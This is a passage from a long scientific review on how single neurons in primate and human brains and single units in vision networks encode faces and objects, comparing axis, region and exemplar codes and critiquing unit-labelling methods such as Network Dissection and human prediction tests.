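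The recordings included 993 signals, 343 from single cells and 650 from small groups of cells that the electrodes could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one image, and those 132 responded to an average of 2.8% of the images. Some responded to very different pictures of the same person or landmark. One of the best-known examples is a cell that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and her written name.

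A steep ramp with a high threshold can explain why a cell in a monkey's AM patch responds to only a few faces, but not why a human cell responds to a person's written name, which has no position in a space of facial features. The human cell is much closer to an exemplar code in the strict sense. Most such cells have nearly all-or-nothing responses, which hardly distinguish one picture of a person from another. A label based on top-activating images should therefore describe them well.

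Even so, "Halle Berry" may be too narrow a label. In a test with 94 images, a cell that responds to one person in a hundred will usually seem to respond to one person or none. If the patient can recognize 5,000 people, that cell would respond to about 50 of them.

### A bounded part of face space

Some cells in the medial temporal lobe respond to several people who are connected in the patient's mind, such as Bill and Hillary Clinton. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether other cells respond to people who merely look alike. They showed 12 patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities and analysed the 1,577 cells that fired often enough. They classed 155 of these as identity cells, of which 53 responded to a single person and 102 to two or more. Their initial statistical test would pass about 5% of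 cells by chance, or 79, so the total is clearly above chance, but some of the 155 may be false positives.

Cao, Wang and colleagues built a feature space by reducing the activations of a face-recognition network to a two-dimensional map on which similar pictures lie close together. They plotted each cell's firing on the map, smoothed it, and outlined any area where firing was higher than in 1,000 versions with shuffled responses. For 42 of the 102 cells that responded to several people, all of those people fell in a single outlined region. Each region covered about 2% to 10% of the map, and the faces inside shared features such as skin tone, eye shape and lip thickness. Cao, Wang and colleagues call this a region-based code.

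Looks and associations are hard to separate because patients tended to rate celebrities who looked alike as more closely related in other ways too, with an average correlation of 0.40. In one comparison, visual similarity alone accounted for 16 cells, association alone for 6, both for 21 and neither for 19. A cleaner test used the faces of strangers the patients had never seen. At least some of these faces fell inside the regions of 26 cells, and those cells fired slightly more for the faces inside their regions than for those outside. Cao, Wang and colleagues also found region-coded cells using computer-generated faces, which patients can have known very little about.

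An outlined region doesn't by itself show that a cell has a bump, because a ramp with a high threshold would also be active in one part of the map and silent elsewhere. Cao, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with distances in the full activation space, which guards against distortions from the flattening but doesn't rule out a thresholded ramp. Their main evidence against a ramp is that an axis code could explain only a small share of cells, not significantly more than chance. This evidence is weaker for cells that rarely fire, because they showed each picture only once, apart from a few immediate repeats, and a straight line fits a sharply thresholded ramp poorly. A grid of faces built around each cell's own axis, like the one Chang and Tsao used in monkeys, would better distinguish a bump from a thresholded ramp.

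### Axes in the human visual cortex

The ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, processes the appearance of objects and passes signals on to the medial temporal lobe. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded from 692 electrode contacts in the ventral temporal cortex of 14 patients, who viewed 500 photographs of objects from 50 categories. At each contact, the researchers measured high-frequency electrical power, which reflects the average firing of nearby cells.

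Linear combinations of network features predicted this power at 85 of the 201 visually responsive contacts in the fusiform gyrus, a ridge in this part of the cortex. Many of the preferred axes had recognizable ends, running, for example, from natural to artificial things or from living to non-living ones. In eight patients, axes fitted to the first set of photographs also predicted responses to a second set. Contacts in the amygdala and hippocampus showed little axis coding.

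A signal averaged over many cells can follow an axis even if no single cell does. If more cells have their bumps near one end of a line than near the other, their total firing rises towards that end. Single-cell recordings published two months later make this explanation less likely. In *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects in human ventral temporal cortex* (2026), Wadia, Reed and colleagues recorded 714 cells from the same part of the brain in 16 patients. Of these, 456 were selective for faces, plants, text, animals or other objects, and 367 of those (about 80%) were significantly tuned to an axis in a space built from networks that classify objects. But significant tuning means only that the axis predicts a cell's responses better than chance, and a cell with a wide bump would pass the same test.

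Wadia and colleagues then asked six of the patients to imagine objects they had just seen. Of 107 axis-tuned cells, 43 became active again, and their responses were proportional to the imagined object's position on the axis each cell had followed during viewing. The axis therefore describes these cells' responses even when no image is in view. The team doesn't yet know where the signal that reactivates the cells comes from, according to Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026).

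### From axis to region to individual

Both studies led by Cao propose a link between these codes. In this proposal, cells in the visual cortex encode an image along many axes, and cells in the medial temporal lobe combine those signals so that they respond only to images in one region of the space the axes form. These cells may then be the basis for cells that represent individuals or concepts.

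Neither study needs a special mechanism for the first step, since rectified axis cells are enough. Take two features, x and y, and a point (a, b) at the centre of the region. Four cells respond as max(0, x − a), max(0, a − x), max(0, y − b) and max(0, b − y). A fifth cell has a baseline firing rate of 1, and each of the four inhibits it. Its response is

max(0, 1 − |x − a| − |y − b|)

This is a bump that peaks at (a, b) and reaches zero when the two differences add up to 1. It requires rectification, because a weighted sum of unrectified ramps is another ramp. A cell for one person could then pool several regions, such as one for frontal views and one for profiles, and also take input from the person's name. This wiring is hypothetical, but it shows that the route requires little.

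To test the route in the brain, Cao, Zhang and colleagues built a map from the preferred axes they had measured in the visual cortex, then looked for cells in the medial temporal lobe that responded to images within a region of it. Of 928 single cells, 106 did, compared with about 46 expected by chance. A typical region contained 20 to 30 images from 10 to 15 categories. A labeller who saw only the category names might well call such a cell polysemantic, although its images lie together on the map.

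The timing of the responses also fits. In the celebrity study, cells for people who look alike began to respond selectively after 264 milliseconds, cells for associated people after 387 and cells for a single person after 438. Activity in the medial temporal lobe was more closely synchronized with axis-coding contacts in the visual cortex than with other contacts there, but influence seemed to run in both directions. The most specific link was very weak, with region-coded cells only slightly more synchronized with the visual cortex when the image lay inside their region (p = 0.045). These results don't show that a particular region-coded cell gets its region from particular axis cells, or passes it on to a cell for an individual.

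### What carries over to a feedforward network

The vision networks that researchers usually try to label are feedforward. An image passes through the layers once, and each unit produces one response. Nothing in them corresponds to the same cell at 80 and at 130 milliseconds, but they can perform the same computation. The model that Shi and colleagues trained to reverse its axis updates its activations as **h**ₜ = tanh(**x** + **Wh**ₜ₋₁), where **x** is the input and **W** holds the connections between units. If it starts with all units at zero, its first two steps are

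**h**₁ = tanh(**x**)

**h**₂ = tanh(**x** + **Wh**₁)

This is also a feedforward network with two layers, whose second layer receives both the original input and the first layer's output. One model unit at two moments becomes two units in different layers. Each has a fixed response function and can have its own label, so a labeller avoids the problem of averaging over time.

Shi and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on whether feedforward networks adequately model even rapid object recognition. The results show that such networks don't reproduce the time course of the cells' responses, but leave open whether a deeper network could arrive at the cells' final code.

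A fixed response function can still have more than one axis. The AlexNet units in the control had only one because their coordinates came from their own layer. In a space of measured image properties, a unit after many nonlinear layers might respond more to rounder faces but less to rounder cars. The label "round things" would then fit its response to faces but be backwards for cars. A researcher can check for this by fitting the unit's axis separately within each category and seeing whether one fit predicts the other, as Shi and colleagues did for cells.

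Familiarity has a looser counterpart in vision networks. A finished network doesn't learn during testing, but some people may have appeared hundreds of times in its training and others never. An axis fitted to people outside the training set might not hold for those in it, and this would be easy to test by repeating the comparison that She and colleagues made in monkeys. Their proposed reason for the change in monkeys, recalling a face from an incomplete cue, requires feedback, which a feedforward classifier lacks. Without an input image, such a network also has nothing like the reactivation that Wadia and colleagues recorded during imagery.

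A network needs only layers and rectification to turn axis codes into region codes, and face networks do contain units with region-based codes. Units for individuals could arise in the same way, by pooling different views of one person. But training a network only to sort photographs of faces would not teach it to connect an actress's face with her written name. It would have to learn that link from other data, such as pictures with captions.

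## Labelling tests and human judgements of single units in vision networks

Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, justify labelling units on the grounds that one layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so single units might serve as meaningful variables for the layers above them. Labelling is also easy to try, because researchers can run a network on an entire dataset and sort the images by a unit's response, whereas physiologists can show a living cell a few thousand images at most. Nearly every labelling method starts with the images that produce the strongest responses. Tests of the labels usually check whether they fit these images or whether people agree with them, and a label can pass either test whether the unit's response curve is a ramp or a bump.

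### How a unit gets its label

The simplest method is to look for what a unit's top-activating images share. A unit in a convolutional network responds separately at each position in an image, so the researcher has to rank the images by either the unit's highest response or, as Klindt and colleagues did, its average response. Highlighting the positions with the strongest responses can show whether a picture of a man walking a dog ranks highly because of the man or the dog.

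Another method is to synthesize an image. A program starts with random noise, works out how changing each part of the image would alter the unit's response, adjusts the image to raise the response, and repeats. The result depends a good deal on how the image is adjusted. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, used a variant that reproduces the activations of a whole layer, and adjusting the pixels directly produced noise-like pictures. They got clearer patterns by adjusting the image's spatial frequencies and shifting or warping the image slightly at each step, so that a pattern had to survive small changes. A synthesized image can show things that no dataset contains, but it shows only one extreme of the unit's range and may include details that the unit hardly needs.

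Newer methods write the label automatically. CLIP-Dissect uses an image-and-text model to score how well each word in a list fits each image, then gives the unit the word whose scores best match the unit's responses. Hernandez and colleagues, in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), trained a captioning program to describe the regions where a unit responds strongly. The program scores phrases higher when they fit those regions much better than they fit images in general, which helps it avoid generic labels such as "an object". In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), Shaham and colleagues gave a model tools to form a hypothesis about a unit, edit images to test it and revise the label. Editing images is useful for finding axis codes because it can change one property at a time.

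### Scoring labels against outlined objects

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the researcher's impression with a score. They combined several datasets in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, and added colours, textures and scenes, for well over a thousand concepts in all. Their procedure for each unit has four steps:

1. Record the unit's response at every position in every image, and find the level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
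2. Enlarge the unit's coarse map of responses to the size of the image, and mark the area above that level.
3. Compare the marked area M with the area L that each concept covers, using the overlap score IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|, with both areas added up over the dataset.
4. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, and call it a detector for that concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

An overlap of 0.04 is a lenient standard for most concepts. The method marks only 0.5% of positions for each unit. Suppose every image has outlined objects and dogs cover 0.5% of the total area. A unit then reaches 0.04 if just 7.7% of its marked area falls on dogs. That is about 15 times what chance would give, so the unit has something to do with dogs, but few people would call it a dog detector when 92% of its marked area lies elsewhere. For very common concepts, the standard can be impossible to meet.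 If walls cover more than 12.5% of the total area, even a unit whose marked area lies entirely on walls can't reach 0.04. Bau and colleagues note that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but keeps networks in the same order. This supports their comparisons between networks more than the label on any particular unit.

Paid raters also checked the labels. They looked at 15 highlighted patches for each unit in a version of AlexNet trained to recognize places, and said whether a given phrase described most of the patches. The first column of percentages below gives the share of units for which raters accepted an earlier, human-written description. The other two columns cover only those units.

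| Convolutional layer | Units with an accepted human description | Second group accepted that description | Raters accepted the automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 49% | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 64% | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 67% | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 76% | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels came fairly close to the human ones in the last layer but were poor in the first, where the dataset had few suitable concepts. However, the raters saw only the patches that produced the strongest responses, and they were asked to approve a phrase already supplied to them. They would surely have accepted "old faces in profile" for the unit in the earlier example, which adds up viewpoint and age.

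The list of concepts is a bigger obstacle to finding axes. It consists mostly of kinds of objects, scenes and parts, and has no head angles, ages or light levels. It divides colour, a graded property, into 11 names. Bau and colleagues also ignored differences of position when they merged labels, so a cat's left front leg is labelled only "cat" and "leg". A unit that followed viewpoint perfectly would therefore get either no label or the name of a category that happened to correlate with viewpoint. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit will score poorly if its concept is missing from the dataset. In one case, the program labelled a unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". A unit could respond to horizontal lines by degrees, for example according to their contrast or spacing, but the label "crosswalk" suggests that it detects a kind of object.

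### Rotating the coordinates

At first, it was unclear whether units deserved labels more than other directions in activation space. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that scored highest on individual units and on random directions, and both sets of images seemed to have themes. They reported "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of such units.

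Bau and colleagues tested this claim on the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activation space and labelled the 256 new coordinates with the same procedure they had used for the units. Although the rotation loses no information, the new coordinates matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the units had. With partial rotations, the number of concepts fell gradually as the angle increased.

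The two studies can both be right about what they observed. Szegedy and colleagues looked for any theme, and people are good at finding themes in a handful of pictures. A random direction may also have a real theme, because an image that activates one unit extremely strongly can rank highest along any direction that gives that unit a large weight. Bau and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the response had to overlap the part of the image showing a listed concept. On that test, training had aligned units with nameable categories far better than chance would.

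But a random direction is a weak baseline, so beating it doesn't show that units are the best directions in the layer. Klindt and colleagues later found directions that scored better than units on a different measure. The count of distinct concepts can also fall because many coordinates match the same few concepts, even if each coordinate still matches something. If a concept's axis were spread evenly over a hundred units, the concept would have no detector before the rotation and probably none afterwards, so it would not affect the count.

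### Detectors with false alarms

Bau and colleagues called their labelled units detectors, but a good detector must also not respond when its object is absent. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained to identify objects or scenes?* (2020), Gale and colleagues measured hit rates and false-alarm rates, the standard measures from signal detection, first for units in AlexNet and then for units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that other researchers had described as object detectors. The units that looked most selective by the usual selectivity measures missed many examples of their object, responded to many other things, or both. Gale and colleagues concluded that such networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

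A unit's top images can make it look much more selective than it is. ImageNet, the usual training set for object classifiers, has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Suppose 1,200 of them show monarch butterflies, and a unit's responses are normally distributed with the same spread for butterflies as for everything else, but average 3 standard deviations higher for butterflies. About 58 of the unit's top 60 images will then be butterflies, but a cut-off low enough to catch half of the butterflies will also let through about 1,600 other images.

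This unit would be a poor butterfly detector, but it might still accurately measure something graded, such as the amount of orange set against black. Gale's results rule out the interpretation that these units respond to all or nearly all examples of one category and little else. The results are consistent with a response that rises gradually with some property, but also with a unit that responds to several unrelated categories.

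### Can people predict a unit's response?

Zimmermann and colleagues tested units without using labels. In their task, as Klindt and colleagues describe it, a participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chooses which of two new images also activates it strongly. The unit's score is the percentage of participants who choose correctly, with 50% expected from guessing.

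*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports an earlier experiment of this kind, which compared how well photographs and synthesized images helped people predict the responses of units in InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet). Participants chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing photographs and 82% after seeing synthesized images.

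In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 human responses about 767 units from nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was nearly ten years old. Their follow-up, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced the participants with an automatic measure and applied it to 835 vision models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units.

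The human task suits axis codes better than labelling does, because participants see both ends of the unit's range. Even the unit from the theory section that mixes 50 properties equally could get a high score, although its top images look almost as varied as random ones. Each property differs only slightly between the nine strong images and the nine weak ones, but the differences add up. Someone who could weigh all 50 properties equally would choose correctly almost every time. Real participants can't do that, but they may notice a resemblance they couldn't describe. A high score therefore shows that people can tell the ends of the range apart, but not whether anyone could name what changes from one end to the other. An exemplar unit could also get a high score.

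The experiment cost $12,000, which is partly why Klindt and colleagues built their own automatic substitute. Their program uses another network to compare each of the two new images with the nine strongest ones, and picks the closer match. It agreed with people moderately well for the early layers of ResNet-50, scoring up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did worse on later layers, so they kept to an early layer for the rest of the study. The program doesn't use the nine weakest images, which are the part of the human task that helps most in recognizing an axis.

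For their main comparison, Klindt and colleagues scored each direction by the average similarity of its top five images. Directions outscored single units by the most when similarity was based on colour, and by less when it was based on category. Their directions also gave higher accuracy than units in versions of the prediction task with less extreme images, although accuracy fell for both.

This scoring method penalizes a linear unit that combines many properties, because its top images have little in common. The highest-scoring directions came from K-means, which sorts images into clusters and takes the centre of each. Images near the centre of a cluster are already alike. The score would therefore be unreliable for directions along which something changes gradually.

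### What a list of labels leaves out

Dey and colleagues argue that studying each unit's preferred image is "not sufficient, and sometimes misleading". Some units respond to very different things, and units rarely respond alone. Even if every unit in a layer had an accurate label, several units together may represent a concept that appears in none of their labels.

Each curve detector in InceptionV1, for example, responds best to a curve at a particular angle, and researchers had already found by hand that angle accounts for the responses of the whole group. A list of labels such as "curve facing up" and "curve facing right" would be correct for every unit, but it would not show that the layer represents angle as a continuous quantity. To see that, one has to compare the units and check how their responses change between the preferred angles.

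Dey and colleagues cite another case from a middle layer of the same network, where other researchers had flattened the activation space into a two-dimensional map. Along some paths on the map, the number of fruit, the number of people or the blur of foliage changed step by step. A label such as "crowds" would name only one end of such a path. The paths are only suggestive, since flattening loses a lot of information and the researchers chose the paths by eye, so Dey and colleagues wanted an automatic method. They warn that people looking along a direction tend to see the property they expect, which is just as much of a danger with a page of top-activating images.

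### A second look at the cat-and-car unit

Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, is the standard example of a polysemantic unit. Cammarata helped make the network's puzzling units well known, and in October 2026 argued in an essay that researchers had misread them. According to a Chinese news report on the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), Cammarata now thinks that the unit responds to V shapes, such as the pointed face of a fox, a burst of flame, the tapering front of a car and the spray from a fireboat, and that round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

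高 describes two changes of method behind the new interpretation. Cammarata's team kept the image-synthesis program close to the activations that real images produce, because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that such a program tends to drift towards whiskers and fur, whether or not they are needed to activate the unit. The team also looked at what suppressed the unit most, so that the explanation had to fit both ends of the unit's range.

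The other famous case is a circuit from *Zoom In*, a 2020 article that Cammarata wrote with Chris Olah and others. A car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog units, which suggested that the network was using spare capacity in the dog units to store cars. On the new reading, these units respond to symmetrical things facing the camera, which can be either dogs or cars. Cammarata reports that AI agents traced the signal and cut connections to see what changed, and that the signal went from these units to separate circuits for cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that no later unit reads out the particular combination in which the car was supposedly hidden, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

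To see what happens when a network has less room, Cammarata also trained the improved architecture, in which 99 to 100% of last-layer units are easy to interpret, across a 300-fold range of sizes. The networks were broadly interpretable at every size. A small network might have one unit for many kinds of car, while a large one might have separate units for particular kinds. In a harsher test, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All information had to pass through this layer, so if networks respond to a shortage of space with superposition, the ten units should have mixed unrelated features. Cammarata reports that all ten were interpretable. One unit for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered round things.

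These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a vision network with too few units will make single units respond to unrelated things. They are less encouraging for finding concepts coded as axes. Later layers can get the direction of a curve from ten curve detectors, each with its own angle, but not from a single unit that responds to curves at every angle. Unless other units carry the angle, the network has lost it. The smaller layer is easier to label, perhaps partly because it represents less.

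Cammarata explains most of the remaining oddities by "recursive generalization", in which a unit develops new responses that branch off from its existing ones. In an example that 高 describes, a unit for yellow rapeseed flowers spreads to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs in fields of flowers and finally to broccoli. A patient observer can connect almost any two things through a chain of resemblances, so watching the unit acquire its responses during training, as Cammarata did, is a much better test of this account than working out the chain afterwards.

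Cammarata reportedly believes that better models are easier to interpret, the opposite of what Zimmermann and colleagues found in 835 models, but they measured interpretability very differently. Zimmermann's participants compared 18 small pictures and might well have missed the V shape shared by a fox and a fireboat. Cammarata had better visualizations, both ends of each unit's range and agents to run experiments. Running the forced-choice task on the altered architecture could settle some of the disagreement. If participants still did no better than they had with InceptionV1, much of the improvement would come from the investigator's tools.

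### Objections, and the language-model results

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes several critical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but thought it did not significantly change the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) also presents Nanda as disputing the claim that most units are readable.

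These are mostly judgements about the state of the field, and they don't address the V-shaped unit. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures could both be right, because someone might have a good label for every unit and still not know how the units work together. Cammarata concedes that how much combinations of units matter is an open question, and that is most of what needs settling for a concept coded along a direction. The essay also describes itself as informal and as a working hypothesis, and warns that the share of units with one job depends on how weak responses are counted and what is regarded as a single thing. Those warnings accompany the estimates for language models, but anyone counting interpretable units in a vision network has to make the same choices.

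The technical papers that followed in November 2026 study language models. At Goodfire, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of unit activations in one model's expert layers, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. Short descriptions written with the help of AI agents predicted with 95% accuracy whether a unit would respond in a given passage or a random one. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that a unit's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used single units to detect harmful text. The units generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

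Tigges and colleagues found that units exert most of their influence through their strongest responses, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so labels based on strong responses should suit such units. Vision units may behave differently. In ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng found that the top 2% of images accounted for only about a tenth of a unit's effect on the network. Part of the gap may come from the two groups' different measures, but a vision unit with so much of its influence in the middle of its range needs a description that covers the middle.

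The choice of test inputs also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants the Goodfire results repeated with gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn on the spot, since the point of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A narrow range of inputs can make units look more selective. In two language models that route each word to a few specialized groups of units, inneratom-ai found that much of the units' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the words. A photograph collection can have a similar effect if nearly every car in it appears from the front or the side, because a unit's response to cars from above will then not count for or against its label.

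### Categories and graded properties

Researchers have judged both category detectors and units that may track a graded property to be interpretable, and a count of interpretable units combines the two. Cammarata's main example of scaling is a unit for cars that divides into units for particular cars. These labels all describe categories. A network could have a perfectly labelled unit for every kind of car and still represent a car's angle or lighting as a pattern across all of those units.

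The reinterpreted cat-and-car unit is more promising. It has two ends, pointed and round, with possible shapes in between. Its axis also has a name, unlike those of many monkey cells that fire to one feature and fall silent to another. But the examples come from the two ends, so a unit that switched on for anything with a sharp corner would produce the same pictures as one that responded in proportion to sharpness. InceptionV1 also rectifies its units, so the round end may reach later layers only as a zero, the same for a football as for a dinner plate.

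To test whether a unit codes pointedness as an axis, one could draw a shape that changes in small steps from pointed to round, then repeat the series in fur, metal and flame. If it does, its response should change steadily along each series and be the same for equally pointed shapes in different materials. Sorting photographs can't test this, since most pointed things in photographs differ from round ones in many other ways.

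The supposed dog units raise a subtler problem because they respond to a particular viewpoint. If we measure viewpoint by how far an object turns left or right, a unit that prefers objects facing the camera has a bump at zero, with its response falling on both sides. If we measure left-right symmetry instead, the same unit may have a ramp. "Facing the camera" is a fair label in both cases, but we can't infer from it how the response changes between a frontal view and a profile, or whether it changes in the same way for a dog as for a car.

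## Controlled images: identity, viewpoint and lighting inside networks

Experimenters need images with known angles to measure how a response changes between a frontal view and a profile. Known angles also let them compare the information in one unit with the information in the whole layer. Researchers have taken this approach furthest with face-recognition networks, because a person's identity stays the same when the angle, expression or lighting changes.

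### A face network with most of its units deleted

*Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (Parde, Colón and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct test. It used the face network whose 512 top-layer units encode head angle precisely as a group but individually carry very little information about it. The 22,248 photographs of 3,531 people were not posed or rendered for the study. Each came with the person's identity and gender, and a program estimated how far the head was turned from the camera.

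Parde and colleagues compared about 31 million pairs of photographs using only a random sample of the units. Their score is the probability that two photographs of one person are rated more similar than two photographs of different people, so guessing gives 0.5. The score was close to 1.0 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16 (a figure given in the preprint), 0.80 with four and 0.72 with two, and it hardly depended on which units they kept.

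For 95% of pairs of units, the correlation between their responses was between −0.17 and 0.17. Repeated information therefore doesn't explain why small samples work this well. Each unit adds something new about who the person is.

Identity explained 66% to 76% of the variance in each unit. These shares are somewhat too high, because with only about six photographs per person, identity would explain 16% of the variance even in random numbers. Correcting for this lowers the average from 69% to about 63%, still far more than gender or viewpoint explains.

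Just over half of the units responded differently to different viewpoints, and 71.5% responded differently to men and women, but the effects were tiny. A rough calculation shows how a layer can encode viewpoint precisely even when each unit is nearly uninformative on its own. If the units were uncorrelated, the proportions of variance they share with viewpoint would add up. At 0.2% each, 32 units would explain about 6% of the variation in head angle, which would reduce the typical error by only 3%. All 512 would explain about 100%. The sum is only a guide, because real units are slightly correlated and Parde and colleagues sorted the angles into five bins to measure these proportions.

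The same figures show that no unit lines up closely with viewpoint or gender. If all units vary about equally, viewpoint accounts for roughly as much variance across the layer as a single unit has in total, so one unit could have held nearly all of it. But viewpoint explained only 1.8% of the variance of the unit it affected most. For gender, the highest share was 4.1%. A search for a "viewpoint unit" or a "gender unit" in this layer would fail however good the labelling method was.

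To check that the layer's principal components separate the attributes, Parde and colleagues tried to predict each attribute from 30 neighbouring components at a time. They predicted each attribute best from the components where its effect was strongest. The effect of gender peaked in two separate ranges, among the first ten components and between about the 164th and the 202nd.

The design limits what the study can show about viewpoint, because the network processed each photograph twice, once as it was and once flipped left to right, and averaged the two results. A left profile and its mirror image therefore get the same 512 numbers, and "viewpoint" means the angle away from frontal in either direction. Cells in the monkey face patch AL have a similar symmetry, but here it is imposed by the averaging. A unit whose response rose steadily from left profile to right profile before averaging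 would have a flat response afterwards.

Parde and colleagues call their units "identity-separator" units instead of identity-tuned ones, because a low response helps to tell people apart as much as a high one does. They suggest that even the view-tolerant face cells of monkeys may carry information about viewpoint weakly and jointly, which experiments that look for high firing rates would miss. The results held in a second face network with a different architecture, but they cover only the layer just before the classifier. Training to classify does not constrain the angle between that layer's units and the underlying factors.

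### Units that prefer one celebrity

*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, published the following year, seems to contradict this. Jinge Wang and colleagues showed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to VGG-16, a network trained to recognize faces. They called a unit identity-selective if its average response differed between celebrities at a significance level of 0.01. Every layer had such units. Some responded distinctively to one celebrity and others to several, and the second kind became more common in later layers.

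Much of the disagreement comes from how "selective" is defined. With ten photographs each of 50 people, a unit passes the test for selectivity if identity explains about 15% of the variance in its responses, when 10% would be expected by chance. All 512 units in Parde and colleagues' network passed a stricter test of the same kind, so they would all count as identity-selective, although none of them detects a particular person.

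A unit's strong response to one person isn't evidence that it is a detector for that person either. If the 50 people's average positions along a perfectly linear unit's axis follow a normal distribution, the unit will have an average of 1.1 people at least two standard deviations above the mean. About a third of such units would have nobody that far above the mean, slightly more than a third would have one person, and the rest would have two or more. A researcher using this threshold would sort them into non-selective, single-identity and multiple-identity units, although they all have the same kind of code.

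Wang and colleagues also tested the selective units on other pictures. A classifier could tell 50 new people apart from these units' responses. With lower accuracy, it could also tell the original celebrities apart when the researchers redrew their pictures in four cartoon styles, reduced them to two-tone black-and-white patterns or turned them upside down. A classifier using the units that had failed the selectivity test failed on all of these sets. Narrow detectors for the 50 celebrities would have nothing to respond to in pictures of new people, so the success with new people counts against such detectors, but not against wide bumps. The cartoon results concern groups of units, and a classifier can find enough information in a group even if a unit that favours one actor in photographs favours another in cartoons.

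Wang and colleagues also found units with region-based coding. Such units fit the findings of Parde and colleagues too, because shares of variance don't reveal the shape of a response. If a unit responded most strongly to one family of similar faces, identity would explain much of its variance, viewpoint would explain little, and the unit would line up with no single attribute. The two teams also examined different layers. VGG-16 rectifies its late layers, so some of its apparent regions may be ramps with a threshold.

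### Factorization and invariance in numbers

Lindsey and Issa turned the difference between invariance and factorization into two scores, which they computed from pictures of objects on natural backgrounds. They started with 100 scenes and made ten versions of each that differed only in one property, such as the pose of the object. Let V be the variance that these changes cause in the layer's responses, averaged over the 100 scenes, and let V_all be the variance over all the images. Then

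invariance = 1 − V / V_all

factorization = 1 − V_shared / V

V_shared is the part of V that lies in the directions in which the other properties change the activations. To find those directions, Lindsey and Issa averaged the responses over the ten versions of each scene, which left mainly the variation due to the other properties. They then kept enough principal components of these averages to explain 90% of their variance.

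The next table gives an invented example with three layers. In each layer, identity produces a variance of 8 along one direction, but the layers respond differently to viewpoint.

| Layer | Viewpoint variance | Angle to the identity direction | Invariance | Factorization | Viewpoint variance along the identity direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly invariant | 1 | 45° | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
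| Factorized | 8 | 90° | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Entangled | 8 | 45° | 0.50 | 0.5 | 4 |

The last column shows how much viewpoint disturbs a reading of identity, and it equals V_all × (1 − invariance) × (1 − factorization). High invariance can therefore make up for poor factorization, but it leaves less viewpoint variance that can be read without interference from identity, only 0.5 in the mostly invariant layer compared with 8 in the factorized one.

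Neither score depends on how the units' axes are oriented in activation space, so high factorization is no reason to expect that labeling single units will recover the concepts.

Lindsey and Issa first applied the measures to existing recordings from 128 sites in V4 and 128 in IT, made while monkeys viewed 64 objects in varying positions and poses on varying backgrounds. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so a high factorization score could arise by chance. They therefore shuffled the identity labels and recomputed the scores for comparison. Factorization was higher in both areas than in the shuffled data, and higher in IT than in V4. Invariance was also higher in IT than in V4.

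They then rotated the average responses to the 64 objects in the IT and V4 data so that the differences between objects lay along the directions in which pose and background moved the responses. This left the invariance unchanged but made a classifier much worse at recognizing the objects. Tolerance to pose alone therefore doesn't explain how well object identity can be read from IT. However, the rotation creates close to the worst possible arrangement of the two sets of directions, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the brain would lose with a more ordinary one.

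### What training keeps and what it drops

Training networks increased factorization for all four properties that Lindsey and Issa varied: background, lighting, object pose and camera viewpoint. Compared with an untrained network, trained ones were mostly more invariant to background and lighting but less invariant to pose and viewpoint.

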